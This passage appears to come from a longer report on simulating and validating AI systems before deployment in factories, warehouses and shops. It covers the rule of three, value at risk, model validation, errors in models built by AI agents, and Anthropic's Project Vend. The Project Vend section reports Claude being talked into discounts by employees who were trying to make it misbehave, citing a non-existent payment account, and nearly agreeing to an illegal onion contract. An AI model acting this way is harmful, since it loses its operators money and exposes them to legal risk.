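These methods cover only the error that comes from having too few observations. Barton states this limitation and assumes either that the analyst knows which type of distribution fits or that the simulation draws directly from the recorded data. If the 200 test notes were all cleanly printed but a quarter of the real ones are handwritten, the true accuracy may lie far outside the 91 to 97 percent range.

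The model itself can also be wrong. *INQUIRE* (Lin, Perry and colleagues, 2025), a study of Amazon's supply chain, considers gaps in the model as well as sampling error and input error. It reports that wrong inputs and missing details together often outweigh sampling error, especially when the number of runs is large. One test compared warehouse arrivals simulated six weeks ahead with actual arrivals. The simulation's average was too high in about 70 percent of weeks, whereas an unbiased forecast would be too high in roughly half. More runs would have estimated that average more precisely without correcting the bias.

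Lin and colleagues correct for this by learning from the simulation's past errors. They cannot do so directly for a scenario that never happened, such as a different level of costs, because nobody observed what the arrivals would have been. Instead, they assume that the ratio of actual to simulated arrivals would have been the same, and say that the result "cannot be fully trusted". A company that simulates an AI before installing it has the same problem, and the AI may change more than costs.

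### Failures that have not happened yet

A warehouse tests a picking robot on 1,000 items and it drops none. If an analyst enters this result into a simulation as a failure rate of zero, the simulated robot will never drop an item, no matter how many times the simulation runs.

The test excludes only high failure rates. If the robot fails on a share p of its picks, the chance of n picks without a failure is

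(1 − p)^n.

If a robot fails on each pick independently with probability p, its chance of completing n picks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A robot that has completed 1,000 picks without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent, which is 30 failures a day in a warehouse that makes 10,000 picks a day. If the robot had dropped one item in the test, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 47 failures a day.

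Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of side effects that did not appear in trials.

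The rule also gives the length of test needed. To be 95 percent confident that failures happen less than once a day, the warehouse needs about 30,000 picks without a failure, or three days' work. To be as confident that they happen less than once a year, it needs three years without one. No company will test for that long before deployment, so the rate of the rarest failures is still uncertain when a company decides whether to deploy.

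The rule assumes that the picks in the test are like those in daily use and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A thousand picks of the same ten products are weak evidence of the failure rate in a warehouse that stocks 50,000. Even a million simulated picks without a failure rule out a high failure rate in the real warehouse only if the simulator includes whatever would make the robot fail there.

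The upper limit is not a good estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as a cautious figure can backfire when it feeds into further predictions or decisions. They recommend using the Bayesian method and all available information. If the analyst starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the robot's expected rate after 1,000 clean picks is about 0.1 percent, or 10 failures a day. Another common starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives about 5 a day.

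If the same robot has worked in similar warehouses, and the analyst judges that experience to be equivalent to one failure in 20,000 picks, the expected rate after the test falls much further, to about one failure in 21,000 picks, or one every two days. This depends on the judgement that the other warehouses are similar, so it is sensible to simulate several rates. If each failure stops the robot for ten minutes, 30 failures a day stop it for five hours, while one every two days stops it for an average of five minutes a day.

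### Averages and worst cases

Rare failures may barely change the average outcome but still determine whether a company regrets a purchase. Two measures from finance and insurance describe the bad outcomes. Value at risk at the 95 percent level is the loss that the company has a 95 percent chance of not exceeding. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases.

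Suppose a warehouse simulates 100 days, and on 95 of them its deliveries are at most 10 hours late. On the other five, they are 12, 14, 15, 19 and 90 hours late. Value at risk is 10 hours, and expected shortfall is 30, the average of the five. If the worst day were 190 hours late instead of 90, expected shortfall would rise to 50, but value at risk would stay at 10 because it doesn't depend on how late the worst days are.

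Expected shortfall needs many runs because it averages only the worst 5 percent of them. With 30 runs, as in the Beer Game experiments by Long and colleagues, that is one or two games. With 10,000 runs it is 500, which is enough to estimate the average well unless a few extreme cases dominate it. The estimate still depends on the distribution of disasters the analyst has chosen.

### Perrier's three-stage logistics model

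Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a way to choose such distributions before anyone has data on the AI. The analyst borrows a "lookalike distribution" from a similar process, such as conventional automation, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. As records from the real AI accumulate, the analyst refits the distribution and tests whether its shape still matches the data.

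The paper demonstrates the method on an invented three-stage delivery operation, with each simulation run representing one day. It compares the operation without AI, with robots that do only the picking ("partial AI"), and with AI at all three stages ("full AI").

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, normally | With AI, when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast, error in percent | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 2% chance: lognormal, mean 3.7 |
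| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | 2% chance: Pareto |
| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Small chance: Weibull |

The paper takes its distributions for the case without AI from the literature, where researchers often use these types for such quantities. The gamma and lognormal distributions produce only positive values, including some large ones. The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extremely large values are rare but far more likely than under a normal distribution. The paper doesn't give the parameters of the Pareto and Weibull distributions for failures.

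Perrier simulates the operation in two ways. One links the stages with a copula, a formula that makes several random quantities tend to be high together while each keeps its own distribution. For example, a large forecast error tends to occur with slow picking. The program adds the three values from each run, and the paper describes the total as a cost or time.

| Copula version | Mean | Chance of a total above 30 | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
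|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Partial AI | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Full AI | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |

The other version uses a Markov chain. Each stage is working, in minor failure or in major failure, and the chance of each state depends on the previous state. AI makes minor failures less likely but adds a small chance of a catastrophic one. Each state has its own random cost.

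| Markov chain version | Mean | Chance of a total above 100 | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39.57 | 4% | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Partial AI | 40.36 | 6% | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Full AI | 43.94 | 11% | 166.60 | 210.77 |

A company should look at more than one risk measure. In the copula table, full AI has the lowest value at risk but the highest expected shortfall. A disaster with a 2 percent chance lies entirely within the worst 5 percent of cases, so it can leave value at risk almost unchanged while accounting for most of the expected shortfall. A manager who looked only at value at risk would choose full AI, even though using robots only for picking has the best average and expected shortfall.

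#### What the numbers depend on

Full AI lowers the mean by about 9 percent in the copula version but raises it by 11 percent in the Markov chain version. The paper's conclusion that AI typically lowers the mean therefore holds only for the copula version. Even without AI, one version's mean is three times the other's, so the two don't estimate the same quantity. Their results follow from the chosen settings, and a reader can't trace why they differ because the paper doesn't give the Markov chain's probabilities.

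The total in the copula version is also hard to interpret, because it adds forecast errors in percent to picking and delivery times. The errors keep their sign. Without AI, their mean is 0, and adding the mean picking time of 10 and the mean delivery time of 3.1 gives 13.1, close to the reported 12.97. A forecast that is too low therefore reduces the total, although it should cause shortages and delays. If the forecast is 15 percent too low on a day when picking takes 10 units and delivery takes 3, the total is −2, which makes no sense as a length of time.

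If the stages were independent, forecast errors would account for about nine tenths of the variance of the total without AI. Much of the fall in value at risk under full AI, from 42.84 to 30.58, therefore comes from the single assumption that AI reduces the standard deviation of forecast errors from 15 to 10.

The "extreme" forecast errors are mostly smaller than the ordinary ones. They average 3.7, and only about one in 20 exceeds 10. The AI's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so about seven in ten are larger than the average extreme error. The published model therefore doesn't include the rare, very large forecasting mistakes that the paper describes.

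Picking failures also seem to be mild. With robots only in picking, normal picks and deliveries would give a mean of about 10.9. The reported mean is 10.86, so the 2 percent of picks that fail add almost nothing. Under full AI, normal operation would give a mean of about 10.3, but the reported mean is 11.83. If picking failures are the same in both scenarios, most of the extra 1.5 must come from delivery failures. With a 2 percent chance of failure, those failures would have to last about 75 units on average, some 30 times as long as a normal delivery.

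Nobody measured that 2 percent or the length of those failures, so the finding that AI brings a heavier tail only reproduces an assumption of the model. The paper presents its results as hypothetical, and its framework would work equally well with measured distributions. The paper also suggests asking a language model to produce sample outcomes while real records are scarce. Those samples would make the assumptions more detailed, but they are no substitute for records because they would not come from observing the warehouse either.

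A company could use the same structure to calculate how long a failure would have to last to cancel the robots' average advantage. In Perrier's example, manual picking takes 10 units on average and robots normally take 8. If failures happen on 2 percent of days, the limit is 108 units. At 1 percent, it is 208. Maintenance staff may be able to judge whether a breakdown could last that long, even if they don't know how often one will happen.

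The company can also check the 2 percent figure. Each run of the model simulates one day, so by the rule of three, the warehouse needs about 150 days without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2 percent. That takes five months at a single site. A vendor with 30 similar sites could collect 150 days of records in a working week, and the company could use them if the vendor shared them.

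## Checking the estimate against the real operation

Even a narrow confidence interval describes only the model, which may not resemble the plant. Analysts check for this through verification and validation. Verification checks that the program does what its designer intended, and validation checks that the model resembles the real system closely enough for its purpose. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) traces the distinction to Fishman and Kiviat in 1968. Verification should catch the mistake if the designer of the housing line's model specified lunch breaks for the technician and the program ignores them. If the designer forgot to include the breaks, the model can be wrong even though the program correctly implements the design.

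The acceptable error depends on the decision. A plant deciding whether to hire a second packer may tolerate a 5 percent error in throughput, while one that promises delivery times also needs the model to predict long waits accurately. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, recommends setting the acceptable error before building the model or very early on. Many organisations leave this until much later. Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, recalls a client that paid a consulting company $500,000 for a six-month simulation study, then phoned Law to ask how to validate the model in five minutes.

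### Testing the program

The most direct test is a trace, in which the program prints every event and the analyst follows a few parts through the line by hand, as in the nine-event table for the three-station line. Following a single case of goods through Dhar's simulated supply chain would have shown that no step delivered it to the shop.

Next come simplified cases with known answers. Python Health Data Science's *Verification and validation*, an online guide, describes several, including extreme inputs and a system with nothing to do. On the three-station line, an analyst could run four:

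- With no arrivals, nothing should happen.
- With 61 arrivals an hour and an inspector who can check 60, the queue should keep growing for as long as the run lasts.
- With exponential times and unlimited queues, the average wait for the manual inspector should come out near 540 seconds.
- With a camera that has exactly the inspector's speed and makes no mistakes, the AI scenario and the baseline should give identical results, provided both use the same random numbers.

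The last test catches mistakes that would otherwise look like an effect of the AI. If a programmer made the AI scenario from a copy of the baseline that still contains last year's demand, the difference between the scenario and the current baseline will not be zero.

Tests like these cover only the features that are switched on. A bug in the rework rule will not appear in a run without rework, so it is safest to add features one at a time and trace a few parts through the model after each. Sargent notes that models written in a simulation language generally contain fewer errors than models written in a general-purpose one, although they run more slowly and are less flexible.

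### Validating the baseline

Validation can start before anyone writes code, with a review of the document that lists the model's assumptions. Law recommends a structured walk-through, in which the analyst projects the document on a screen and moves to the next line only when everyone in the room agrees with the current one. Law also suggests meeting away from the workplace, for example in a hotel, so that people pay attention. At one such meeting about a transport system, the staff who knew the operation found that a significant share of the assumptions supplied by head office were wrong.

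In another of Law's studies, an oil company wanted to know how many new tankers, at $200 million each, it needed to carry crude oil from Alaska. Only one company representative attended the first meeting. At the walk-through two months later, Law learned that bad weather affected the port in more complicated ways than the analysts had heard. Law also learned that when a refinery had no room for a tanker's oil, the company sold the excess to a competitor, a rule nobody could have worked out from loading times.

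Records need checking as well. An oil company gave Law 857 tanker-loading times, one of which was far longer than the rest, and a person who worked on the loading recognised it as a recording error. The maintenance department of a car factory overstated the reliability of its machines to make itself look good. Even with sound data, the analyst can choose the wrong distribution. Law fitted five distributions to the same 200 service times and simulated a single machine with each. The best-fitting distribution gave an average wait of 4.36 minutes, while the normal distribution gave 6.04 minutes, which is 39 percent too high.

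Once the program runs, people who know the plant can review its output. In a stricter version, called a Turing test, they receive real and simulated records without labels and try to tell them apart. If they succeed, the analyst can use their reasons to find what the model lacks. An animation is weaker evidence because it can look right even when the assumptions behind it are wrong. Law describes a newly promoted manager at a sweet-packaging plant who knew nothing about the model, saw its animation and exclaimed, "That's my system!" The model gained credibility at once.

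Law considers comparing a simulation's output with historical output the most definitive test of the model. A US Air Force agency wanted to know how changes in maintenance logistics would affect the share of time its bombers were ready to fly. It first simulated nine past months under the existing rules and got an availability of 0.873, compared with 0.9 in the records. The agency accepted the 3 percent error because even 0.873 would leave enough bombers for the missions.

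Comparing the simulation with the real operation on more than one measure can reveal differences that a single measure would miss. For the paper-products plant that wanted a third machine, the simulated throughput of the two existing machines was within 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the real figures. Simulated utilisation was off by 2 percent for one machine and 11 percent for the other, whose operator was not following company policy.

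Standard statistical tests are of limited help here. They assume independent observations, but successive parts on a line tend to be late together. They also test whether the model and the plant are identical, which they never are. Law thinks it is more useful to consider whether the difference is large enough to change the decision. According to Sargent, analysts in practice mostly compare graphs, which requires extreme care.

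A plant with a year of records can estimate the inputs from January to June, simulate July to December with the orders that actually came in, and compare the results with what happened. The model is less likely to pass this test by accident than one that uses the same months for estimating the inputs and checking the results. Sargent recommends comparing several sets of conditions, such as busy and quiet months, since a model can be accurate in one and wrong in another.

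### The scenario that has not happened

All these records come from the plant without the AI, so they can support the baseline but provide little evidence about the plant with the AI, which is the scenario that matters to the buyer. Suppose two analysts model the housing line, where packing is the fastest station. They agree that the inspector can check 50 housings an hour but disagree about machining.

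| Housings per hour | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Machining capacity | 55 | 80 |
| Output today, inspector checks 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output with a camera that checks 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Estimated gain | 5 | 10 |

Both models match today's output exactly because the inspector is the bottleneck in both, but one predicts twice the gain of the other. The plant could use its machining records to tell which model is more accurate, since machining would be busy 91 percent of the time in the first and 63 percent in the second. Today's records contain no information about some other inputs, such as how often staff will act on the camera's flags.

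Plants also tend to run within a narrow range of conditions. Reha Uzsoy, a panellist in Akcay and colleagues, makes this point about fast approximate models that learn from field data, but it applies to any check against historical data. If a packing station has never received more than 50 housings an hour, there is no record of how it performs at 60, the rate it would receive with the camera installed.

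Law writes that there is no completely definitive way to validate a model of a proposed system, and that if there were, the simulation might not be needed. Confidence in the model depends on how much the proposed system has in common with the existing one, so it is harder to trust a model that replaces a person with a camera than one that adds a third paper machine. Sargent writes that a high degree of confidence in a model is usually not possible when nobody can observe the system.

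An analyst can reduce the remaining uncertainty by running the camera's software on stored images, which tests one part of the AI scenario separately. The analyst can also test the model on a past change. If the plant added a second packer in 2024, the analyst can give the model the 2023 settings, add the packer and compare the predicted rise in output with the real one. A model that correctly predicted the effect of one change deserves more trust about the next than a model that has only reproduced a steady year, though it may still be wrong about a camera.

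A third option is to compare the model with another that somebody built independently. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one model is wrong, whereas two models that agree could, as Law warns, contain the same error.

### Models written by AI agents

In the past, few companies could afford a second model. Uzsoy estimates that a dedicated team needs a year or more to develop a working simulation of a large semiconductor plant, and that one or two engineers are then needed to run and maintain it. AI agents can now build smaller models in minutes, and two papers from November 2026 show how far to trust the results.

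Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira used agents to build factory models from written descriptions. They compared each model with their own reference model, running both 100 times. An agent's model counted as valid only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its difference from the reference fell within 5 percent for throughput and utilisation and within 15 percent for queue lengths and waiting times.

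Across all versions of the experiment, 207 of 243 attempts were valid. Six hit a limit on computing and produced no model. The other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Half of these came from one task, in which the agent stopped the stations for the operator's break but left the operator assigned to an unfinished part. Throughput was right, but the operator appeared busy 94 percent of the time instead of 88. In another task, the description said that demand had doubled, and in all nine attempts the agent doubled it again, although the starting model already included the increase. In two attempts at a third task, the agent read minutes as hours. It still found the best arrangement of buffers, but the throughput was 60 times too low.

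Checking that a model builds and runs caught none of these errors. After seeing how the agents failed, the researchers wrote eight further checks, including Little's law and a rule that nobody may work at a stopped station. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but also 21 of the 207 valid ones. A model with demand doubled twice passes every check of this kind because it is internally consistent. Only a comparison with the intended description, or with another model, can expose the error. Comparison also misses some errors. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models, comparing them with the reference models caught 32.

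The largest test was a workshop that welds steel foundations for offshore wind turbines, with 13 operators, a welding robot and four overhead cranes. Experts had already published a model of it, in which each foundation took 4.84 working days. An agent working from a 2,400-word description wrote three separate models in the programming language Python, and in all three each foundation took about 6 percent longer. The researchers checked the published model stage by stage and found that it kept the wrong crane occupied during one operation. Pernas-Álvarez, who had helped write the original study, corrected the model, and the time rose to 4.98 days. Agents then built nine new models from the corrected description, and all nine came within 0.4 percent of that time.

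Each Python version took about 14 minutes and $2 of computing, while the researchers estimate that an engineer would need two weeks. At that price, a company can afford to build an important model twice. But having one AI build nine models from the same description mainly confirms that the description is clear and that the AI follows it consistently. Nobody compared the models with a working plant, and the researchers leave that step to the human modeller.

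In *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation*, Reider, Döring and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of a small physical demonstration factory that researchers use for experiments. Their agents read a log of what each machine did and when, estimated the inputs and wrote the simulation. The agents ran on a language model that a company can host itself. The team tried this on recordings from three days and compared each simulation with its recording.

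| Recording | Items | Error in activity times | Error in throughput | Error in mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 11.8% | +500% | −2.8% |
| B | 38 | about 7% | −3.3% | +6.3% |
| C | 37 | 5.1% | +0.5% | −38.7% |

In recording A, the simulated steps took roughly the right amount of time, but the simulated factory finished all 18 items, while the real one had finished only three when the recording stopped. The agents did not recognise that the other 15 were still in progress, and they also shortened the time between arrivals by a quarter without any reason in the data. In recording B, the agents treated steps that every item goes through as optional because the unfinished items had not reached them yet. In recording C, most of the gap arose because the real average included 24 unfinished items, while the simulated one included only finished items.

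The system asks the user to approve a report after each phase, and a second AI agent reviews the code, but neither safeguard exposed these problems. Reider and colleagues estimate that changing fewer than 30 lines would correct each model, and suggest automatically comparing simulated throughput with the number of items actually finished. This check would have immediately exposed the problem with the model of recording A. The study also tested the models against the same recordings the agents had used to build them, so even the good results for recording B show only that the model can reproduce the day it was built from.

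### Predictions set beside measurements

The best evidence about a simulation of an AI system would be a prediction recorded before installation and a measurement taken afterward. None of the factory, warehouse or freight studies described so far provides both for the same system. The Italian factory's 70 percent gain is a forecast, the Turkish hood line has measurements but no forecast, and the London hospital never installed its platelet model. The closest figures are for forecasts of existing operations, such as Amazon's simulated warehouse arrivals, which were mostly too high.

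Online retailers have gone furthest in testing AI both in simulation and in real use, because they can assign products at random to different ordering methods. Madeka and colleagues at Amazon turned historical records into a simulator and trained an ordering program in it. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), they reported that the program beat standard methods both in simulation and in real use. At Alibaba, Liu and colleagues reported in *AI vs. Human Buyers* (2023) that algorithms whose orders were final produced fewer stockouts and less stock than human buyers did. These results suggest that gains from ordering software in simulation can carry over to real use. However, it is much easier for a simulation to get the direction of an effect right than its size, and a buyer needs to know the size to work out whether the system pays for itself.

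*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business for testing language models over long periods. Each task is simple, but the models' performance often deteriorates as the simulated weeks go by. The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, then set up a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how the simulated results carried over. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first month, in 2025, when the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

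Da Costa reports in *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* that the shop lost $200 of the $1,000 it started with. The benchmark gave no predicted figure to compare with this because it was a general test, not a model of that office. The reasons for the loss are more useful than the amount. The largest drop in the shop's value came from metal cubes that Claude bought and then sold for less than it had paid. Claude also gave discounts to customers who asked for them in chat, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

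Some of these failures resemble the loss of coherence that the benchmark was designed to measure. For example, Claude announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days. Other failures came from the customers, Anthropic employees who began trying to make Claude misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. A simulation includes customers who haggle and play tricks only if its designers think to add them. Customers in an ordinary office might have been kinder, so the shop's financial loss is probably a poor guide to how other shops would do, too.

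Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared in the project's second phase. Newer models ran the shop, the stock system showed what each item had cost, and Claude had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic made these changes over the same months, so the results do not separate their effects, though Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful.

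Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have overrated the manager. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far". Shop simulations have meanwhile expanded, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists a successor to Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year, as well as a version in which several AI agents compete.

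### The first months after adoption

Most AI scenarios assume that the software already works and staff know how to use it, but real factories have to get to that point first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied American manufacturers using data they had collected with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. They found a J-curve, in which productivity and profitability fell in the short run after firms adopted industrial AI, while firms that had adopted it before 2017 and survived grew more strongly over time. Adopters held more unfinished work on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut staff.

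The losses fell mainly on older businesses. Among older plants, about a third of the loss was associated with abandoning structured production management, such as setting targets and tracking performance. A simulation of a camera or a scheduler would leave out this part of the loss because it has nothing to do with the software's accuracy. The data predate today's AI agents, so the size of the loss may be different now. The growth of early adopters also somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because firms that failed are missing from the comparison.

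An analyst can add the transition to the model, at least roughly. Suppose the camera will raise the housing line's output from 50 to 55 an hour, but for the first 12 weeks the line makes only 45 while staff learn and engineers adjust the threshold. With 40-hour weeks, the plant loses 2,400 housings, then gains 200 a week, so it needs another 12 weeks to make up the loss. Over a first year of 50 working weeks, the net gain is 5,200 housings instead of the 10,000 that a model without the transition would predict. If the difficult period lasts 25 weeks, the first-year net gain is zero.

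Before installation, the company can only guess how long that period will last. It can get a better figure from the vendor's other customers or, more reliably, from its own first site.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the AI runs on live data and the company records its decisions without acting on them. This supplies the inputs that a vendor's test leaves out, at little risk to production. Suppose the camera runs on the three-station line for four weeks while the inspector works as usual. At 54 parts an hour and 40 hours a week, 8,640 parts pass the camera, about 86 of them defective.

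| | Vendor's figure | Four weeks of shadow operation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 74 of 86, or 86% | 77% to 92% |
| False alarms among good parts | 2% | 257 of 8,554, or 3% | 2.7% to 3.4% |

The plant now has a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is 1.5 times the vendor's figure. At ten minutes per re-check, flags would occupy the technician 34 percent of the time instead of 26 percent. The sensitivity is still uncertain because defects are rare, so the vendor's 90 percent could be right.

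Calculating these figures requires knowing which parts were really defective. If the plant treats the inspector's verdict as correct, every defect that the inspector misses and the camera catches counts as a false alarm. To avoid this, a second person can re-check every part on which the inspector and the camera disagree, plus a random sample of the parts that both passed.

Shadow operation works less well for AI that places orders. Suppose the planner orders 50 cases and the AI would have ordered 30. The next day, the AI bases its decision on the stock left by the planner's order. After a month of this, the log doesn't show the sequence of orders the AI would have placed if it had controlled the stock. An analyst can instead feed the recorded demand into a simulation where the AI's orders determine the stock. Neither method shows how suppliers would respond or whether staff will act on the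 AI's recommendations.

### Pilots and staged rollout

The company has to use the system to learn those things. In a pilot, it tries the system at one site or on one line and compares the result with a similar site or line that carries on as before. If output rises by 4 parts an hour on the pilot line, and by 2 on the other line because of easier orders, the camera accounts for about 2 of the 4 extra parts.

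Simulation can help decide how long the pilot should last. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 13 parts a day, and the daily difference in output between the two lines has a standard deviation of 30 parts. If plant staff already know how much the lines normally differ, 20 working days give a margin of error of plus or minus 14 parts, so the pilot could easily end without showing whether the camera helped. After 80 days the margin is about 7.

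The plant can then put the pilot's measurements back into the model. Suppose the plant had assumed that staff would act on 80 percent of flags and gave that guess about as much weight as 20 observed flags. In the pilot, staff acted on 90 out of 150. Counting the guess as 16 out of 20, the updated rate is 106 out of 170, or 62 percent. With this rate and the sensitivity measured in shadow operation, the model estimates that the system would deal with 54 percent of defects instead of the 72 percent the company had expected.

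Measured inputs also help explain why a prediction failed. The formulas for the three-station line gave a mean cycle time of 569 seconds with the camera. Suppose the mean in the pilot is 690 seconds. The camera needs 36 seconds per part instead of 30, which accounts for about 24 of the 121 extra seconds. Packing takes 57 seconds instead of 55 because packers have to set flagged parts aside, which accounts for another 79. About 18 seconds remain unexplained. If the new inputs had explained almost none of the gap, the model's structure would probably be at fault, and measuring the same inputs more precisely would not help.

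Pilots also reveal events that nobody thought to simulate. During the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both AI agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a case like this, an analyst can add illegal proposals to the next simulation and count how often the AI accepts them.

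A pilot can overstate the benefit of a full rollout. The staff may be volunteers, the vendor's engineers may be there every day, and the site may be the company's best. If one shop in a chain uses an AI that orders generously from a shared warehouse, it may also do well partly because the other shops run short. Comparing it with those shops then exaggerates the AI's benefit, which shrinks when every shop switches. Simulation is useful here because it can represent all the shops using the AI at once.

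In a staged rollout, the company extends the system in steps and can stop between them. A company with 12 warehouses might randomly divide them into four groups of three and switch one group each quarter. The warehouses still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have switched, and the random draw keeps managers from putting the easiest sites first. Before each step, the analyst records the model's prediction for the next group. By the end, the company can compare several predictions with measured results, which is more than most published studies offer.

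The checking continues after the last warehouse because suppliers, products and staff change, and the AI itself may receive updates. Sargent recommends a review schedule for any model used over a period of time. Uzsoy notes that updating and revalidating a simulation quickly enough to keep up with changes in the plant remains an open research problem.

### Where trials are costly or dangerous

Law's case for simulation is that experiments on the real system are usually disruptive or too expensive, and sometimes impossible. The oil company could not buy a spare $200 million tanker to test whether it needed one. A firm planning a new warehouse cannot find out how long the queues will be by building a tenth of it first. When an AI system controls a furnace or a heavy truck, a trial may injure someone, and a few months without an accident would be little evidence about rare ones anyway. A simulation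 can repeat a burst tyre in fog ten thousand times. It also lets the analyst run the same bad week with and without the AI, which no real trial can do.

The counterargument is that danger makes a model's errors more serious without making the model any better. The simulated truck meets only the hazards that the simulation's designers included, at the probabilities they chose. People also trust models more than they should, either because the animation is impressive or because of the money already spent. Uzsoy warns that the high cost of a validated plant model creates pressure to use it for further purposes, which companies should resist as far as possible when a mistake would have serious consequences.

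A company can usually test an AI in the real operation without giving it unsupervised control, so it need not rely on simulation alone. It can run a furnace's AI in shadow mode for a year without letting it touch a valve, or put a safety driver in a self-driving truck. The driver's interventions provide data, but they also prevent the company from seeing what would have happened otherwise. An analyst can simulate those few seconds from the recorded positions and speeds, which requires much less extrapolation than simulating the whole journey.

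When expense is the only obstacle to a trial, a simple calculation can help show whether to run it. Suppose a system costs $400,000, and the company believes it has an 80 percent chance of bringing in $600,000 and a 20 percent chance of bringing in $100,000. Buying it immediately would gain the company $100,000 on average. If a pilot reliably revealed which case applies, the company would buy only in the good case and gain $160,000 on average, before paying for the pilot. The pilot is therefore worth up to $60,000. If the chance of success were 98 percent, the pilot would be worth only up to $6,000, and the company could reasonably skip it.

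The 98 percent may be reasonable if the plant has already installed the same camera on three similar lines and the model predicted all three results well. If the figure is only the share of simulated runs in which the camera paid for itself, it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, and the pilot may be worth far more than $6,000.
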